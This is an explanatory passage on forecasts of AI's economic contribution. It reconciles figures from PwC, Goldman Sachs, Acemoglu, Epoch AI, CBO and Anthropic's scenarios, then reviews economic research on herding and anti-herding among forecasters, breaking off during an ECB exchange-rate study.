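# Herding in forecasts of AI's economic impact, and what past technology projections predict

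## What do the headline forecasts of AI's economic contribution measure?

Forecasts of AI's economic impact estimate how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use artificial intelligence. Consultancies, investment banks, budget offices, international bodies, AI companies and academic economists all publish them. PwC, the accounting and consulting network, issued one of the best known in 2017, and many more followed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Ten such forecasts may represent fewer than ten independent judgements, because forecasters read one another and draw on the same studies. Some forecasters may also herd, which means they move their published figures away from their own best estimates and towards other people's. Testing for herding requires figures that describe the same quantity, and most of these do not.

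Published estimates of the extra growth AI will bring over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compiles fourteen estimates. The lowest, about 0.07% a year, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. The highest, 30%, comes from a model that the research group Epoch AI built to simulate automation.

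The two ends of that range measure different things. Acemoglu estimated a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's 30% is the whole growth rate of the world economy, including the roughly 3% by which it grows anyway, so the extra growth is about 27 percentage points. AI Frontiers also finds a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, an economist whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. That ratio matches 18 divided by 0.71, but the 0.71% is Acemoglu's total for ten years and the 18% is growth in a single year. Converting Acemoglu's total to a yearly rate and subtracting 2% of ordinary growth from Korinek's figure gives a ratio above 200.

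### Output, productivity and money

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is that value with the effect of price changes removed. Growth is the yearly percentage change in real GDP. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so growth that goes from 2% to 3% has risen by one percentage point, or by half. Many reports write "AI adds 1.5% to growth" when they mean 1.5 percentage points.

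Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. RAND, a US research organisation, splits its growth into better-skilled labour, more capital per worker and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP). TFP compares output with labour and capital combined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* explains. The same technology raises TFP by less than it raises labour productivity, because greater efficiency makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment, which also raises output per hour. Cunningham quotes a 2024 forecast for the United States by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. In its 2025 follow-up, the OECD forecast 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for the countries most exposed to AI.

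The gap between GDP and TFP gains can be wider. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models a modest, a substantial and an extreme case for the United States. In the substantial case, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% above the path without AI, while TFP is only 3.1% higher. The rest of the GDP gain comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger.

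Labour productivity and GDP can also diverge if AI puts people out of work. In the extreme case, GDP is 32.4% higher and unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%, which implies about 45% more output per person still in a job. Definitions of labour productivity vary too. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the economic projections for the US Congress, divides output by the number of people in the labour force instead of by hours, according to *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026).

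Forecasts in dollars need more careful reading than forecasts in percentages. A gain in trillions of dollars may be for one future year or the total over many, and it depends on the size of the economy and the prices the forecaster used. PwC's 2017 figure of $15.7 trillion is the gain in 2030 alone. International Finance's *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity* reprints the figure from the company's release.

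Company revenue also differs from GDP because it includes what a firm pays its suppliers, so adding up revenues along a supply chain counts the same output several times. The release that announced PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) also puts the revenue moving between companies in 2025 at $7.1 trillion, none of which need be new output. Market size measures what customers spend on AI products, not what they gain from them, which can be far more or far less.

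Some forecasters also count value that GDP largely misses, such as the benefit to a household that uses a free chatbot. Korinek and colleagues, however, give no value to AI used at home, and thirteen of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's compilation have no entry for the surplus that consumers enjoy beyond what they pay. Forecasters also disagree about whether to count better and newer products. In 2017, PwC expected these products, and the consumer demand they stimulate, to supply $9 trillion of the $15.7 trillion it forecast. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, excludes them.

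### From a level gain to a yearly rate

Two kinds of statement account for most of the forecasts. A level gain is how much higher output will be in some future year than on the baseline, the path the economy would follow without AI. A growth gain is the number of percentage points AI adds to growth in each year of a period. If output grows at a rate g without AI and at g + x with it, then after T years the second economy is larger than the first by a factor of e to the power xT. Setting that factor equal to one plus the level gain gives

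growth gain per year = ln(1 + level gain) ÷ number of years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. The logarithm of 1.07 is 0.0677, and a tenth of that is 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 0.7. Dividing 7 by 10 gives nearly the same answer, because the gain is small.

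The method of converting a total gain to an annual rate matters when the gain is large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas converted a prediction that people will be "10 times richer in 15 years" to 16.6% growth a year. The formula above gives 15.4% because it assumes continuous compounding, while Moll and Imas compounded annually. Both figures are total growth, not growth added to a baseline.

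A yearly average also depends on the forecast's end year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and, in the fuller passage that Cunningham quotes, 3.7% by 2075. Those gains average 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 percentage points a year, respectively. The projected boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, above all three averages.

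PwC's 2025 forecast is that AI could add up to 15 percentage points of growth by 2035, which many readers will take to mean an economy 15% above baseline. Suppose the world economy would grow 3% a year without AI, or 34.4% over ten years. Fifteen extra points make that 49.4%. The economy is then 1.494 ÷ 1.344 times the baseline, which is 11% above it, and annual growth is a little under 1.1 points higher. This is consistent with PwC's own description of the gain as one point a year. An economy 15% above baseline would need 1.4 extra points a year and would have grown by almost 55%. The release makes the misreading more likely by giving its two weaker cases as "8%" and "1%", with no mention of points.

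### The forecasts side by side

The "Points a year" column gives each forecast as percentage points of extra growth a year where the conversion is sound. It does not convert TFP to GDP. The figures for CBO and for Goldman Sachs in 2026 come from Bales (2026), *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW.

| Publisher and date | Published figure | What it measures | Region and horizon | Points a year | As given by |
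|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | 14% higher, $15.7 trillion | GDP level | World, 2016–2030 | 0.9 | International Finance |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | 7% higher | GDP level | World, ten years | 0.7 | Cunningham |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | just under 1.5 points a year | Labour productivity growth | US, ten years after wide adoption | 1.5, start date open | Cunningham |
| McKinsey, June 2023 | 0.1–0.6 points a year | Productivity growth | 47 countries | 0.1–0.6 | Cunningham |
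| Acemoglu, April 2024 | at most 0.71% | TFP level | US, ten years | 0.07 | Cunningham |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | 30% a year | Total growth of output | World, by 2035 | about 27 | Cunningham |
| IMF, April 2025 | about 1% | Productivity level | Europe, five years | 0.2 | Cunningham |
| PwC, April 2025 | up to 15 points | Cumulative GDP growth | World, to 2035 | about 1 | PwC |
| OECD, June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Labour productivity growth | US and UK, ten years | 0.4–1.3 | Cunningham |
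| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | 1.5% higher | TFP and GDP level | US, to 2035 | 0.15 | Penn Wharton Budget Model |
| CBO, February 2026 | 0.1 points a year, 1.0% higher | GDP | US, to 2036 | 0.1 | Bales |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 0.3 points a year | Growth | US, not before 2027 | 0.3 | Bales |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher | GDP level | US, 2030 | 0.4, 2.0 or 7.0 | Korinek and colleagues |

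Several of these rows are hard to compare even after conversion. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption, and its analysts noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, once about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Nobody knows when that decade will start, so the figure cannot be compared with a forecast for 2035. The bank's 0.7 figure is for world output and its 1.5 figure is for American output per hour, so the two do not contradict each other.

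In Anthropic's scenarios, growth rises steeply, which the averages don't show. The extreme case adds an average of 7 percentage points a year to growth over four years, but growth in the final year is 15.4%, compared with 2% without AI.

Sources disagree about what the 0.1 points in the CBO row measure. Bales lists the figure as GDP growth, Third Way, a US think tank, describes it as TFP growth, and AEI, another think tank, calls it a boost to productivity. The news site Kitco reports it as ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) of additional output. If the figure is TFP, and if capital responds as the OECD economists assume, the effect on labour productivity would be closer to 0.15 points. Reports of Acemoglu's ten-year maximum also differ slightly, with Bales giving 0.66% and Cunningham 0.71%.

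The region a forecast covers matters as much as its unit. The OECD estimates that the gain in several other G7 countries will be up to 50% smaller than in the United States and the United Kingdom. PwC's 2017 forecast of a 14% gain for the world averaged 26% for China with less than 6% for developing countries. A difference between an American figure and a European one may therefore reflect different mixes of industries more than different opinions of AI.

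Only the ten-year forecasts for American productivity by Acemoglu, the OECD, Penn Wharton and CBO are comparable. Raising Acemoglu's 0.07 by half converts it to labour productivity, and the forecasts then range from about 0.1 to 1.3 points a year. That twelvefold spread is still large, but much smaller than the several-hundredfold gap between 0.07 and 30.

### Headline forecast and house forecast

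A headline forecast is the single figure that makes a report famous. It is frequently the top case or one that holds only under a condition, so it often differs from what the publisher expects to happen. A house forecast is what the publisher assumes in its regular economic projections.

CBO (2026) sets its projections "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes", and they already include the effect of generative AI. Total growth still averages only 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, because a slow-growing labour force holds it down. PwC's 15 points, by contrast, come from the best of three scenarios, which depends on responsible deployment and public trust. The worst scenario yields 1%.

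The gap between a headline figure and an actual forecast is widest for Epoch AI's 30% growth. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said that he did not personally predict growth of that size for the United States over the next ten years, although the model produces it with some reasonable settings. Anthropic assigned no probabilities to its three scenarios, so none is the company's forecast, even if 15% growth is the figure repeated most often. An earlier Anthropic figure was repeated in much the same way. In November 2025 the company extrapolated from conversations with its chatbot Claude to estimate an extra 1.8 percentage points a year of US labour productivity growth, and stated on the same page that this was not a prediction. Two months later its researchers allowed for the tasks at which Claude fails, which lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to The Decoder. Also allowing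 for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

House forecasts tend to err on the side of caution, and their AI component is small compared with their uncertainty. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger boost from AI than 0.1 points, but doubted that anybody can know. Still, a house forecast commits its publisher to one path for the whole economy, which a headline forecast seldom does.

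Mixing the two kinds can count part of AI's effect twice. This happens when a headline gain is added to CBO's 1.8%, which already includes some of that effect. Bales needed a no-AI baseline for his projections of US government debt, so he first subtracted AI's 0.1 points.

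## How does a forecaster arrive at a number?

The highest of the comparable forecasts for American productivity is about twelve times the lowest, and much of that spread comes from how forecasters build their numbers. Some add up the gains from individual business uses of AI, while others feed assumed gains into a model of the whole economy. Others reason from how electricity or computing affected productivity, and still others multiply a few shares that describe how much work AI can do and how much it saves. In each method, the result depends largely on one assumption.

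### Adding up business uses

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) is the best-known forecast of this kind. It lists 63 uses of generative AI across 16 business functions, such as customer service and software engineering, and estimates how much each would save firms in costs or add to their revenue. The total is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. This assumes that firms have already adopted the uses, and it isn't tied to a specific date.

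To turn potential into growth, McKinsey had to estimate how quickly firms adopt the technology and what workers do with the hours it frees. These estimates produced its forecast of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Whether the economy gains at all depends on the assumption about freed hours. If a call centre answers the same calls with half its staff and the other half find no new work, the company saves money but GDP does not rise. McKinsey's successor study for the United States, *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025), starts from hours of work instead of business uses and arrives at about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, which also depends on adoption.

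### Feeding gains into a model of the whole economy

A list of business uses also leaves out how firms, workers and customers react to one another. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains how the firm tried to include those reactions in its $15.7 trillion forecast. Its economists first estimated statistically how AI affects labour productivity and combined the results with an earlier PwC study of job automation. With the German research organisation Fraunhofer, they then scored types of product on how much AI could improve their quality, personalise them or save buyers time.

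Both sets of results went into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates households, firms and governments and adjusts prices until supply meets demand. In the simulation, new firms enter the market, AI-enhanced products become cheaper and trade shifts between countries. Simulated world GDP in 2030 is about $114 trillion without AI and up to 14% higher with it.

The result depends most on the size of the gains assumed at the start. The simulation can spread and enlarge them, but it provides no evidence that AI will produce them. PwC tested its result in three ways. Delaying the expected adoption by ten years cut the 2030 gain from 14% to 9.8%, a later and steeper take-up gave 12.5%, and a 35% smaller benefit from better product quality gave 13.3%. None of these tests changed the estimated effect of AI on productivity, which accounts for about 55% of the gain over the whole period.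 The range of 9.8% to 14% therefore understates the uncertainty. PwC's 2025 scenarios cover a much wider range, from 1 to 15 points of growth.

### Reasoning from electricity and computing

Instead of estimating AI's effects task by task, forecasters can assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use two precedents. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electric motors, an increase of 1.3 points. In the United States, growth rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread. Aghion and Bunel conclude that AI could add between 0.8 and 1.3 points to annual productivity growth over the next decade.

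This calculation attributes the whole acceleration to the technology. The result also depends on the period chosen for comparison. European growth fell to 1.4% a year in 1933–1938, and American growth fell to 1% in 2008–2017. Compared with those later years, growth was 1.7 points higher during the electricity boom and 1.2 points higher during the computing boom.

A forecast based on an earlier technology depends heavily on the chosen start date. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because early factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one central shaft. Owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines only once each machine had its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground, so the gains from AI should begin about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would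 put them in the early 2050s.

Goldman Sachs relies less on history. AI Frontiers says the bank treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, with the gains coming through investment in new equipment. But the bank's economists derived their 1.5 points a year from an estimate of how much labour AI could save. They used the electric motor and the personal computer mainly to gauge the timing and to check that a boost of this size had happened before.

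Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, works from more recent history. In a 2026 talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he extrapolates from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

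### Multiplying task shares

The task method breaks the economy into tasks and asks how many of them AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gave it the form that most later work has followed:

TFP gain = exposed share × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could perform or speed up. The next term is the fraction of those tasks for which using AI will be profitable within the forecast period. The cost saving is the fraction by which AI cuts the labour cost of each such task. The formula includes the labour share because AI saves on wages but not on buildings or materials, so a 27% saving on labour lowers the full cost of a task by less than 27%.

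Hulten's theorem justifies multiplying these terms. In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total TFP by the size of that fall times the activity's share of GDP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the published inputs. Acemoglu's are 0.20, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.535. Multiplying the first two gives the share of GDP that AI affects within ten years, 4.6%. Multiplying the last two gives the fall in the cost of those tasks, 14.4%. The product of these two results is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years.

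The widely quoted 0.71% comes from an April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The formula gives 0.71% if the labour share is 0.57 instead of 0.535. Acemoglu considers even these figures too high, because the measured savings come from tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects harder tasks to yield less.

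### Why the same formula gives ten times as much

In addition to their historical comparison, Aghion and Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula. Multiplying 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, which is 10.3 times his result. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their value to his, divided by the logarithm of 10.3.

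| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Share profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.06 | 3% |
| TFP gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 2.33 | 100% |

Nearly half of the gap comes from exposure, mostly because the estimates define it differently. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly shorten the time a task takes. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, which is a much looser test. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.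 None of these definitions includes a forecast of how much AI will improve.

The dispute over profitability, which accounts for a third of the gap, is more about future costs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, based on costs at the time. Acemoglu keeps that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within a decade, and note that a 50% annual fall would raise it to about 80%. Their treatment is easier to defend on this point because computing costs were already falling, but they still rely on evidence about images to forecast a technology that mostly handles text.

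The cost-savings estimates come from a few workplace studies. Acemoglu averages a 14% gain among customer-service staff and a 40% gain on professional writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers gained 55.8%, and they replace the customer-service figure with the 25% gain that the same workers reached after a few months. With so few studies, adding or dropping one changes the average a lot.

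Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu, when they combine the lowest value of every input, and 1.24 when they combine the highest. The formula makes it easy to see which inputs forecasters disagree about, but it does little to settle which values are right.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues updated the method in September 2026, using the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios described earlier. They replace the profitable share with diffusion, the fraction of the work AI could do that people actually use it for, and measure the cost saving as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and the logarithmic saving is 0.45, or a 36% fall in cost. With a labour share of 0.60, the TFP gain is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3.2%. The full simulation, which does not rely on Hulten's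 approximation, gives almost the same gain.

| 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost of each task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

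The modest scenario reaches by 2030 roughly the TFP gain Acemoglu expected over a full decade, with almost the same saving per task (26% against his 27%). The extreme scenario's TFP gain is about twenty times as large. In the same logarithmic split, 37% of the difference is due to diffusion, 33% to savings and 31% to the reach of AI.

The scenarios assume that AI's reach and diffusion change a great deal in a short time. From data on the use of Claude and a US Census Bureau survey of firms, Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and was used for 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of the economy's tasks. By 2030 that share rises to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, an increase of about threefold to more than twentyfold within three and a half years. The 2026 values are based on measurements, but the 2030 values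 are assumptions, so the similarity between the substantial scenario and the 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies does not confirm those forecasts.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 for their own expectations and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it.

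GDP rises by more than TFP in all three scenarios because firms invest more when productivity rises. Automation adds to this investment by moving whole tasks from workers to machines, which raises demand for capital even when the cost saving is small. In the substantial scenario, TFP contributes about 3 points of the 8.3% GDP gain and the additional capital contributes a little over 5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

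That step also depends on an assumption about how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues let the capital stock rise 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital. If it rises only 1%, the GDP gain in the substantial scenario falls to 6.4%. If investors supply any amount at an unchanged return, the gain rises to 10%. In the extreme scenario, the same two assumptions give gains of 21.3% and 43.3%, so two forecasters who agree on everything AI does in the workplace could still differ by a factor of two on the GDP gain.

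### New products, faster research and explosive growth

The task formula has no term for goods and services that don't exist yet, or for AI that speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. PwC's simulation does include better products, but it relies on a value for them that PwC's economists found hard to estimate.

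Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, also point out that if firms automate a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, they save nothing at first. The gains come later, because machines improve quickly and human labour improves slowly. A formula with one fixed saving per task leaves out these later gains.

There is also a limit to how much cheaper tasks can raise productivity. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement one another, so a firm cannot easily use more of the work AI does to make up for the work it does not do. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of labour's tasks, or 18% of all production by cost. If AI did that work for free, their equations imply that TFP would rise by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.18)² − 1, or 49%, and then stop rising. The 15.4% growth in that scenario comes from AI taking over many tasks within a few years, and would fade once it had done so.

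Models that predict explosive growth need a feedback loop in which growth leads to more growth. Today, adding capital such as machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. But if machines could do nearly all tasks, including building more machines, output could grow as fast as the economy reinvested it. Epoch AI's simulation, the source of the 30% forecast, works largely this way. Spending on computing power buys more automation, and the added output pays for more computing power.

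The other loop runs through ideas. A new drug design or chip layout can benefit everyone at once, so growth in living standards depends on how quickly researchers produce ideas. In the equation that Korinek and colleagues use,

growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

the exponent expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. Research input must grow 2.86 times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep growth steady. Without AI, ideas grow 1.67% a year in their model, and research spending has to rise by about 4.8% a year to sustain that.

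Suppose AI does the research, and each 1% added to the stock of ideas raises research input by some percentage because better ideas make AI researchers cheaper or more capable. If that percentage is below 2.86, each round of progress is weaker than the last, and the economy ends up richer but not growing permanently faster. Above 2.86, each round is stronger, and growth in the equation speeds up without limit. AI Frontiers gives an example of such accelerating growth, with rates of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. It names Aghion and Bunel among the economists who consider this possibility, but they call the size of the effect difficult to quantify and leave it out of their 0.68-point estimate.

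In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the feedback is far too weak for an explosion. Research spending is a share of GDP, and a 1% larger stock of ideas raises GDP by about 1% in the long run, well short of the 2.86% needed for an explosion. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.61% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, and they do not let new ideas improve AI itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, reports that more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

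## What counts as herding, and how can it be tested?

Two economists who put the same workplace studies into the same task formula will publish similar growth figures even if neither has read the other's work. Similar figures are therefore weak evidence of herding, and outsiders rarely see the private estimates that would show whether it occurred. Economists have had to infer herding from large collections of published forecasts, mostly of growth, inflation, company profits and exchange rates, and their tests often give conflicting results.

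### Four reasons why forecasts look alike

The simplest explanation for clustered forecasts is common information. Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that forecasts may cluster without herding because forecasters share public data and established techniques. An unexpected event can also make forecasters appear to herd. After a recession that nobody foresaw, every growth forecast turns out too high, as if forecasters had made the mistake together.

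Forecasters also learn from one another. Suppose an economist estimates from her own work that a technology will add 1 percentage point to annual growth, while her competitors' forecasts average 2 points. If she considers their average as reliable as her own work, her best estimate becomes 1.5. Publishing 1.5 is honest, and probably more accurate than publishing 1.

Learning can still go wrong when many people learn from a few. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews the theory of informational cascades, in which people see what others chose, reasonably decide that those choices outweigh their own information, and copy them. Their information then never reaches anyone else, so a long run of identical choices may depend on the first two or three. Cascades form most easily around yes-or-no decisions. A forecast can take any value, so it usually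 reveals some of the forecaster's own information.

The economist might also believe 1.5 but publish 1.8 to protect her reputation, because being wrong along with everyone else would hurt it less than being wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. In their model, capable managers tend to receive the same signals about an investment, so agreeing with others makes a manager look capable. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on their paper, showed that managers in this model would herd even without the assumption about shared signals, except in degenerate cases.

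Anchoring happens when people start from a number they have already seen and adjust too little. Broughton and Lobo trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who reported in 1974 that neither familiarity with the task nor financial incentives reduced anchoring. If the economist read the figure of 2 before starting work, she might arrive at 1.8 and sincerely believe it. Her published forecast would be the same as if she had herded, but she would also give 1.8 in private. A forecaster can also anchor on her own earlier figure.

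### The incentive to stand out

Forecasters can also gain by differing from their peers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled a profession in which everyone has the same information and agrees on the probabilities. In their model, some clients monitor accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best in the previous period.

When forecasters compete for publicity, their published forecasts can differ even if they all believe the same thing. Suppose 20 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%, and that those who name the right figure share the publicity equally. If all 20 forecast 2%, each can expect 2.5% of the publicity (0.50 ÷ 20). A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Once ten forecast 2%, five forecast 1% and five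 forecast 3%, no one gains by switching, because each can expect 5%.

Real forecasters also care about accuracy, which limits the spread of their forecasts. In an earlier version of the model, *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts* by Bennett, Geoum and Laster, wages depended on both accuracy and publicity. The forecasters whose wages depended most on publicity made the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

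Reputation may therefore push forecasters in different directions at different points in their careers. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grow older and more established. This fits the idea that newcomers stay close to the group until they have established their reputations. But Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, notes that Lamont tested whether the scatter of forecasts changes over a career, which does not show whether forecasters gave too much weight to other people's forecasts.

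### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

In 2006 Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test that does not require anyone's private estimate. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain the reasoning. An honest forecaster publishes a figure that is equally likely to prove too high or too low, and this holds whether the figure is above or below the consensus. Someone who believes in a high figure but shades it down towards the consensus will find that it proves too high less than half the time. The test statistic is

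S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high + share of forecasts below it that prove too low)

An S of 0.5 means no bias towards or away from the consensus, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means anti-herding. Suppose 20 forecasts are above the consensus and 14 of them prove too high, a share of 0.7. Another 20 are below it and 12 prove too low, a share of 0.6. S is the average of the two shares, 0.65, which suggests anti-herding. With only 40 forecasts, the standard error of S is about 0.08, so chance could just about explain the result. With 400 forecasts, the standard error would be 0.025, and the same result would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

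Averaging the two shares protects the test against shocks that affect all outcomes. If an unexpected boom raises every outcome, fewer of the high forecasts turn out too high and more of the low ones turn out too low. The shares might change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7, but S would still be 0.5.

Bernhardt and his co-authors applied the test to company analysts' profit forecasts and found anti-herding. The analysts gave too much weight to their private information, and so overshot the consensus. Pierdzioch and colleagues also found anti-herding in more than 20,000 forecasts of new housing construction, and stronger anti-herding was associated with lower accuracy in Canada and the United States. Broughton and Lobo tested forecasts of a monthly index of American manufacturing, first against the consensus and then against an anchor, and found that forecasters moved away from both.

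A different method gives the opposite answer for company analysts. In theory, as more analysts make forecasts, the forecasts draw together if analysts want theirs to be close to the others and spread out if they want to stand apart. *Do financial analysts herd?* applies this prediction to a large database of profit forecasts and reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

### Following a forecaster's revisions

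Another group of tests uses repeated forecasts of the same event. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, studied monthly forecasts of economic growth in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for the years 1993 to 1996. Forecasters could revise their figure for each year up to 23 times. Gallo and colleagues fitted this equation:

new forecast = constant + a × own last forecast + b × last month's group average + c × last month's spread + error

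A positive b means the forecaster followed the group. If a + b − 1 is also negative, following the group narrowed the gap between the forecaster and the group. Gallo and colleagues found that forecasters did move towards the previous month's average, and warned that a group can converge on the wrong figure this way. They also advised against treating the spread of such forecasts as a margin of error for their average, because the forecasts are not independent. But the equation cannot separate herding from learning, since last month's average may contain information the forecaster lacked.

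Clements makes a more damaging objection, using a simpler version of the test in which researchers check whether forecasters who were above the consensus tend to lower their next figure. Random error can produce this pattern without any imitation. Suppose a forecaster believes growth will be 2%, the same as the consensus, but a quirk in her model makes her publish 2.4% in one quarter. The quirk is gone by the next quarter, so she publishes 2% and moves back to the consensus without having looked at it.

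Clements calls any part of a forecast that makes it differ from others without improving its accuracy noise. In his model of forecasters who ignore one another, the test measures a slope equal to

−(variance of noise) ÷ (variance of noise + a term that grows with the variance of real economic shocks)

The slope is zero when there is no noise and approaches −1 when noise dominates. Any negative slope counts as herding under this test. In the comparison with outcomes, the same noise looks like anti-herding, because an accidental upward error tends to put a forecast above both the consensus and the eventual outcome. Forecasters who never read one another's work can therefore seem to herd on one test and anti-herd on the other.

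Clements found this contradiction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of economists. A further test, based on a + b − 1, is unaffected by noise in his model and rejected independence for only 13% to 20% of forecasters. He concludes that noise, or forecasters' imperfect view of the economy, explains the results better than herding does.

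### The exchange-rate study

The same contradiction appears in Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB). The paper uses forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency, mostly from investment banks. Allayioti and Garratt ran the revision test separately for each forecaster, currency and forecast horizon.

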